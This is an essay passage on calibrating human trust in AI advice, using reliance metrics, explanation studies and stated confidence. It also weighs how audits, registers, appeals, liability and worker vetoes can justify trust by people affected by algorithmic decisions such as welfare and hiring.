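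The most useful reply to the objection is that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Ryan himself accepts such trust. He says an eBay customer relies on the website's algorithms to work but trusts the company to deal with fraud. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* adds that institutions can respond to being trusted. A manufacturer that knows drivers are counting on its cars can inspect more of them, but a car is no less likely to break down because its driver is counting on it. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treat the AI system itself as part of an institution. They argue that the system can be trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts of a decision, and publicly provides evidence of both.

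Redirecting trust to institutions helps identify whom to blame, but an operator still has to decide whether to accept the recommendation on her screen. A vendor's honesty and care don't guarantee a good model, nor does their absence guarantee a bad one. She needs to know whether the organisation keeps its commitments, such as reporting known faults, and how often the model is right in cases like the one in front of her. Ryan would call her assessment of the model's accuracy a judgement of reliability. Engineers usually call it trust, and the research on calibration follows their usage.

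### Warranted and unwarranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust in an AI model relative to a "contract", an explicit or implicit standard such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet that standard. A person trusts the model to do so if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

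A user's trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Wealthy developers may produce both better interfaces and better models, so the two often go together. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

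The definition suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse without changing anything else.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more operators' trust changes with the quality of the model, the more of that trust was warranted. An organisation could test this by deliberately weakening the model in a training exercise, where doing so would harm nobody.

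Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record. Similarly, people trust a doctor who cites respected studies, and they also trust one who has made correct diagnoses for years. Most operators can judge the record more easily, but it is only useful if past cases resemble future ones. For example, a model's accuracy on typed applications doesn't show how accurate it will be on handwritten ones.

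Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. An experiment that asks people whether they trust a model with a trivial task therefore does not measure trust. This is a reason to be cautious about laboratory studies, where a participant who follows bad advice usually loses much less than a patient or a benefit claimant would.

### Calibration

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call an operator's trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not, and too little leads to disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as most AI systems are.

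People's stated trust in an AI system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Everett and colleagues report that people often say they trust a system but do not use it. People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust suggests. In a study across several cultures, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to both. An organisation that wants to know whether its operators trust a system to the right degree should therefore examine their decisions as well as ask them.

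To do this, it needs the operator's own answer, the model's advice, her final answer and the truth. The informative cases are those in which she and the model first disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often she switches to the model's answer when she was wrong and the model was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the model was wrong.

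An operator who always follows the model has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. Good calibration means scoring well on both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cautions that there is still limited research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator working alone is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a model is right in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong where she is wrong. Out of 1,000 cases:

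| Operator's first answer | Model's advice | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

If she keeps any answer on which she and the model agree, her final accuracy is

0.72 + 0.18 × RAIR + 0.08 × RSR

Different ways of handling the 260 disagreements then give these results:

| What the operator does | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
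|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Judges fairly well | 80% | 40% | 89.6% |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Judges well | 90% | 50% | 92.2% |
| Judges perfectly | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The operator who judges fairly well has some ability to tell good advice from bad. She switches in 80% of the cases where the model is right and only 60% of those where it is wrong. She would still do slightly better by following the model blindly, because when the two disagree, the model is right more than twice as often as she is. To beat blind following, she needs

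RSR > 2.25 × (1 − RAIR)

Calibrated trust therefore requires her to recognise the cases in which the model is likely to be wrong. Following a 90% accurate model 90% of the time is not enough. If she chose those cases at random and used her own answer in the rest, she would be right 89% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues similarly say that trust in a model's correctness depends on knowing which patterns distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

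The 98% ceiling also depends on the model's and the operator's errors being independent. If the model failed only in cases that the operator also got wrong, they would both be wrong in 100 cases, and even perfect judgement about when to trust the model would give only 90%. An organisation that wants its operators to improve on the model's accuracy should therefore prefer people who know things the model does not.

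### Do explanations help?

Recent experiments mostly find that when a model explains its advice, people follow the advice more but don't get much better at choosing when to follow it. This falls short of many developers' hope that explanations will let operators see when the advice is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that drew on several types of data and was correct in 75% of trials. Some participants got one overall recommendation. Others also got a separate recommendation for each type of data, a plain-language explanation, or both. Reliance counted as appropriate when participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice.

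| What participants saw | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 61.8% |
| With a recommendation for each type of data | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 63.9% |
| With both | 66.9% |

The improvement from 61.8% to 66.9% came from following the AI more often. The groups did not differ in how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. The AI was right three times out of four, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 75%, higher than any group scored. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in following could have lowered scores.

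*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with explanations that showed which features had mattered, and with no explanation. Participants accepted more good advice with examples than with features (RAIR rose by between 0.3% and 32.9%). They also accepted more bad advice with examples than with no explanation (RSR fell by between 1.0% and 24.6%). The ranges are so wide that the size of either effect is very uncertain.

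Explanations may also have no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. The groups did not differ in confidence in their decisions or in how much they said they relied on the AI. In every group, people were almost as confident after wrong advice (about 5.7 on a seven-point scale) as after right advice (about 5.8). A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) likewise found no significant difference in performance between people who received AI help with explanations and those who received it without them.

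The effect of an explanation may depend on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. After reading a text explanation, participants without experience of AI switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. When the AI was right and the experienced participants had been wrong, they switched 51.1% of the time after reading text. Bar charts misled this group more often than text did, and they switched to wrong suggestions 59.0% of the time.

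Even the experienced readers of text were far from well calibrated. If the operator in the worked example switched at their rates, she would be right about 86% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the model. The comparison also does not show that experience made people more careful, because those who had used AI before may have differed from the others in other ways.

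*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the system offer supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce disuse without encouraging misuse. This seems sensible because explanations mainly make users more likely to follow the system's advice, but the system has to estimate the user's trust correctly. If it treats justified doubt as undue suspicion, its explanations will push the user away from a correct answer.

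### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can help more directly, because it may indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the model in the worked example marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and gets only 50 of those right but 850 of the other 900. If the operator follows the model in the 900 cases and uses her own judgement in the 100 uncertain ones, where she is still right 80% of the time, she gets 930 right. That is more than either she or the model gets right alone, and she doesn't have to judge the model's reasoning.

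This works only if the model is wrong more often on the cases it marks than on the rest. If it marked 100 cases at random, it would be right in about 90 of them, and replacing its answers with her own would leave the operator with only 890 right overall. Before showing confidence scores to operators, a developer should check whether the model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

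*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises several studies in which people relied less on language models that conveyed uncertainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This difference is small, but it is larger than the difference in confidence between right and wrong advice. Participants apparently responded more to how sure the AI was than to whether it was correct, so a confidently wrong model could easily mislead them.

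### Deciding first, feedback and training

An operator can also write down her own answer before she sees the model's, mainly to keep her judgement independent. If she sees the model's answer first, she may overlook the same things as the model, and the share of cases that good judgement could get right falls from 98% towards 90%. Recording her first answer also lets the organisation calculate her RAIR and RSR, which it can't do from her final decision alone.

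However, people who decide first can still be swayed by bad advice. The participants who switched to wrong suggestions after reading text explanations had all made their own choice beforehand, as had the people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments who absorbed a biased network's judgements about faces. Neither result shows whether they would have done even worse if they had seen the advice first. Deciding first also takes time, because the operator has to work through every case herself, so an organisation might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

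Operators need feedback because they otherwise learn about a model's errors haphazardly. Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. This can be an overreaction. An operator who sees a model misread an obvious date may reject its advice about a rare disease, even though the model may be better than she is at spotting that disease. A monthly report of the model's results on a set of cases with known answers, broken down by type of case, would help her judge the model better than the one error she happens to remember. The report should also show how often she was right to overrule the model, because she needs to know her own weaknesses as well as the model's to calibrate her trust.

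Training could teach the same patterns in advance. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is less useful, because it gives the operator no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If she responds by overruling the model more often, whether it is right or wrong, her RSR will rise and her RAIR will fall. If the model is more accurate than she is, her decisions will probably be worse overall. Training is also no guarantee, since the doctors misled by a language model had already taken a 20-hour course on AI.

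### Why fluent answers make calibration harder

People who write about a subject they barely know often hesitate, use terms wrongly or leave gaps, and readers learn to treat these as signs that the writer may be mistaken. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, so its operator loses a clue that usually works with colleagues.

The style also encourages the wrong kind of trust. Pritchard notes that generative AI answers questions much as a knowledgeable person would, which leads people to attribute thought and understanding to it. Computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot. Someone who thinks of the system as a sincere and well-informed adviser may stop asking how often it is right about this kind of question.

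Explanations written by a language model can also lead operators to trust it too much. According to *Adjust for Trust*, people tend to believe long explanations that sound plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that explanations may oversimplify or misrepresent how a system reached its decision. Even if an operator checks an explanation and finds no fault in it, the explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

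Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also make people scrutinise its reasoning less, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). In the worked example, the operator and the model agree in 740 cases, and both are wrong in 20 of them. No disagreement alerts her to these errors, and a persuasive explanation makes her even less likely to look again.

Fluent prose can mislead operators in the same way as the polished interface. If a developer replaced a model with a less accurate one that wrote equally well, and operators trusted it just as much, their trust would be what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted. Making the model write badly would remove this false signal but also make the model less useful. A better option is to ask it for something the operator can check quickly, such as the line in a bank statement that shows an undeclared payment. She can then look at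 the statement herself instead of relying on how well the model writes.

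## What can justify trust from people who have no control

A caseworker who uses a model for a year sees hundreds of its recommendations and hears how some of the cases turned out, so he can learn when the model tends to be right and calibrate his trust. A claimant cannot do this because she sees only the decision about herself. She also cannot inspect or adjust the model, and if she needs the money, she cannot refuse to deal with it.

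A claimant's trust can still be warranted, but only through other people who check the system on her behalf or have to answer for its failures. An operator's trust is warranted if it would fall when the model got worse. A claimant can similarly ask whether, if the system got worse, she would see anything change or anyone would step in. A certificate gives her a reason to trust the system only if the agency would lose it when the system got worse.

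Possible grounds for trust among people who have no control over an AI system include independent audits, published safety arguments, public registers, notice and explanation, appeals, investigations, liability, and representatives who can veto the system. Airline passengers already depend on several of these.

### Why passengers can trust an airline

Air passengers cannot inspect the engines or control how the pilot lands, but most passengers' trust in large airlines is justified. Regulators certify aircraft and license pilots. Investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer examine serious accidents and publish what they find. An international treaty requires airlines to compensate the families of people who die. Pilots risk their own lives if they fly unsafely, and anyone can look up how rarely airliners crash.

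These arrangements can fail, as they did when regulators certified the 737 MAX and passengers in 2018 trusted an aircraft that did not deserve it. But regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide after the second crash, within five months of the first, and the NTSB published its criticism of the assumptions behind the design.

A benefit claimant is in a weaker position than an airline passenger. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and it costs the airline money and customers. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of its mistake, and the refusal saves it money, at least at first. A passenger who is afraid to fly can also usually take the train, but a claimant has no similar alternative.

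### Audits and New York's hiring law

An auditor can examine a system that the affected person will never see. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

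The auditor calculates impact ratios, which the Barcelona audit also used. People who speak of "passing" mean a ratio of at least 0.8, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with this law.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may still have followed the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

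*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios published in 13 reports were above 0.8. *Applied and Filtered* misreports this as the share of audits that passed. About 15 ratios fell below 0.8, which is enough for every report to have contained one.

Gerchick and colleagues then did a larger search and, by early November 2024, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers cannot realistically find or use these documents.

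An applicant who did find an audit might still learn little from it. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the selection rate for women is 0.9 times the rate for men. The tool also selects 40 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

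For tools that produce a score, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women did, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.92. But if an employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, they might be 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67.

How much a pass should reassure an applicant depends on how often biased tools pass too. Suppose half of all tools are biased and 98% of the fair ones pass:

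| Share of biased tools that pass | Chance that a tool which passed is fair |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52% |
| 20% | 83% |

The applicant learns very little from the lenient audit. Nobody can fill in this table for New York, because that would require knowing which tools are really biased.

An audit law also needs someone to check that employers comply. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DCWP had particular trouble finding violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary (reprinted by the blog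 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

Enforcement may improve. DCWP has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the agency in general, because it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

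Stricter enforcement would not settle what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Funding limited the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, although the auditors had identified privacy and governance as possible risks. Holstege and colleagues note that auditors often lack access to data and that the law does not always require audit reports to be disclosed. An audit justifies trust only if the auditor could examine enough to reach an unfavourable verdict and the public would have learned of that verdict.

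### Registers and published safety arguments

A public register lists the algorithms a government uses, so outsiders at least know what to ask about. Its value depends on who fills it in. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), so a tool an agency overlooks will be missing from the register.

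*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* tested how much people could learn from one entry in a Dutch city's register. The entry described Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies. The researchers drew a map of the system, mostly from the register, and asked six people to correct it in two workshops. Two worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations, but none took part as a welfare claimant.

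The city staff who took part added the politicians who approve such software. The civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of Avola. The register's only entry on this was "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", meaning that the city had assessed the effects on fundamental rights and on data protection.

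The researchers obtained the rights assessment and found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights. But the answer to the form's question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. The researchers warn that merely declaring an assessment may give the public a false sense of security.

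A rights assessment resembles a safety case. Publishing the assessment lets people with a motive to find faults look for them, and an ombudsman could have challenged the missing error rate at once. A claimant who never reads the assessment can then reason that some critic would probably have pointed out any obvious flaw. Her reasoning fails if no critic has the time or expertise to check it, or if the agency left out unfavourable evidence or has since changed the software. Critics can request unpublished documents under freedom of information law, but the civil society staff thought that few ordinary citizens would manage this.

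### Notice and explanation

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026, after more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), warns that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy. People often don't know that an organisation used AI, and they lack effective ways to challenge the results. The committee wants a new law requiring organisations to say when they use AI that can significantly affect people. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they would also have to explain the AI's purpose in a way people can understand. High-risk systems would need approval in advance.

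These are only recommendations. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments. Some American states have already acted, including Illinois, where employers have had AI-specific duties to give notice since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies such as lenders that score creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They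 must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, and what they will do if it occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the assessment to a regulator. The EU has postponed the assessment requirement, along with others, to December 2027.

A specific explanation is useful because the affected person is an expert on her own life. If an agency tells her only that it used an algorithm to assess her claim, she has nothing to dispute. But if it tells her that she scored badly because she is registered at two addresses, she can reply that she moved in March and the old record is out of date. Crick (2026) observes in *Human rights in the loop* that a general account of how a system works may reveal little about what happened in an individual case.

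A person affected by an AI system's decision cannot tell from an explanation of her own case, even a good one, whether the system treats people like her worse than others. An applicant rejected for lack of experience would need to know how the employer treated other applicants with the same experience. Only someone with access to many cases can find this out, so a right to explanation does not replace an audit.

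### Appeals to someone who can change the result

*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It is the closest she comes to control, because it concerns the decision that matters most to her. But many organisations offer appeals that are unlikely to change anything. In the city that uses Avola, a complaint about a decision ends up with the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have missed the error. Dutch parents could take their childcare benefit cases as far as the Council of State, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

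The UK committee says that a human's mere presence in the process is not meaningful involvement. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, explains that the reviewer, much like any effective operator, needs independent information, authority and time.

California's new law on automated management may show how hard this is to put into practice. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must first have a person corroborate the system's output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions how useful this check is if the person relies on the system's own numbers. It cites a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that a system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people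 automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Suppose a worker fell behind because her scanner kept failing. A supervisor who only rechecks her productivity figures will corroborate the dismissal, but might decide against it after asking her what happened.

Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 joint enforcement action.

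Even a fair appeals process corrects only the errors that people contest. Suppose half of the people an agency wrongly refuses suspect a mistake, a third of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The agency then corrects only about 13 in 100 of its wrong refusals, although the 80% success rate makes its appeals look generous. It could correct more by treating each successful appeal as a reason to check similar cases. The city that uses Avola kept no error figures, and the researchers suspect that it handles complaints one at a time. If so, it would treat complaints with the same cause as unrelated mistakes.

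### Investigation and liability

Aviation investigators look for the cause of an accident so that others can prevent the next one. A similar body for AI would give people reason to think that a fault that harmed someone else is less likely to harm them. The inspector general's investigation of the Kenwood gun alert worked a little like this, since the school district agreed to adopt his recommendations. But investigators can only examine failures that somebody has noticed, and they need evidence, which the Dutch childcare benefits inquiry could not fully obtain.

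Liability can influence an organisation even when nobody is watching it. A person who knows that an organisation must pay for its mistakes can infer that it has a motive to avoid them. The strength of that motive depends on how often the organisation actually pays. Suppose an agency saves €3,000 each time it refuses a claim, and one in 20 wrongly refused claimants wins €5,000. Each wrongful refusal then costs the agency €250 on average, far less than it saves, so it has no financial reason to be careful.

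Who pays for harm also matters. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. The principle is sound, but in a case like the gun alert, the vendor, the school district and the police could each have prevented the harm, so a court would still have to divide the blame.

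Regulators can impose fines where individual claims are too small or too hard to prove. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule. A fine that large may well deter other companies, but the people harmed by the decisions still have to claim damages separately.

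### Representatives with a veto

For decades, German employers have needed the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. An employee who has never seen the software can infer that council members, who would also be monitored by it, were able to object and did not.

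This protection has gaps. Council members may not understand the software, or may accept it in exchange for something else, and job applicants do not vote for the council.

Critics of participation say it is expensive, the participants are unrepresentative and officials ignore them. There is some evidence for each criticism. The city that uses Avola lacked the capacity to involve citizens in its rights assessment. The mapping study needed interviews, surveys and two rounds of workshops to examine one piece of software, and its participants were professionals. The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps because they were more interested in what happens to a person than in how a system works. Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after its Participation Council, which had no veto, advised it to stop.

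But a group does not have to be representative to find hazards. One of the ombudsman's employees pointed out that government records about an applicant might be out of date, so Avola could apply the rules correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Representativeness matters much more when a group can block a system, because the group then decides for people who may disagree. A city could therefore consult small, well-informed groups about what might go wrong, but give a veto, or at least a power to delay, only to a body that affected people have chosen.

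### Reassurance without improvement

The Dutch government's national register lists "Increasing trust in government" among its goals. A city could achieve this goal by publishing reassuring descriptions of a bad system. Surveys of trust cannot show whether people trust AI too little or too much. For example, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but not whether those systems deserved it.

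This is a serious objection to judging registers, notices and audits by how people feel about them, but a weaker objection to the measures themselves, because some of them improve systems whether or not the public pays attention. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* cites research in which registers had a "disciplinary effect", as organisations that had to fill them in took stock of their algorithms and the risks. The effect of a disclosure depends largely on what an organisation must do before it can truthfully make it. For example, any city can write "Yes" beside the name of an assessment, but it has to look for errors before it can publish an error rate.

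### When distrust is the right response

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system that combined records from many public bodies to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled it unlawful because it breached the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system reached its results.

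A resident of a neighbourhood the government had chosen for SyRI was justified in distrusting the system, even though she had no evidence that it made mistakes and the court did not find that it did. Nobody outside the government could examine the model, people did not automatically learn that it had flagged them, and they could hardly appeal against a flag they did not know about. If SyRI had become much less accurate, she would have seen no difference.

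Distrust in this sense means declining to accept official reassurance until someone independent can test it, and supporting those who try, such as the organisations that took SyRI to court. It doesn't require believing that every flag is wrong. It can harm people, because someone who distrusts the welfare office may not claim money she is entitled to and needs. But an agency that wants her to claim should give her better grounds for trust, since asking her to be less suspicious would only expose her to the same risks.

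### Conditions for warranted trust

For an affected person's trust to be warranted, a system that can seriously harm her should meet these conditions:

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| She learns that a system influenced the decision and gets reasons specific enough to dispute | Mostly argument. New York's experience is evidence that a duty to give notice achieves little without enforcement. |
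| Someone independent examines both the software and the staff, and publishes the results | Evidence that this finds problems, from Barcelona and from the Dutch student grant. Less evidence that organisations then correct them. |
| The organisation counts its errors and looks for patterns in complaints | Argument, with a strong precedent in aviation. |
| An appeal reaches someone with independent information and the power to change the result | Argument, with evidence from the Dutch childcare benefits of the harm that follows when appeals fail. |
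| Those who could have prevented a failure pay for it | Argument. |
| Representatives whom affected people have chosen can stop or delay the system | Argument. Amsterdam is evidence that officials may override advice, but not that a veto would have led to a better decision. |

An agency that uses an algorithm to stop someone's income should meet all of these conditions, while a library that uses one to suggest books could reasonably skip most of them. Until the agency meets them, a claimant has good reason to keep copies of everything she sends it.
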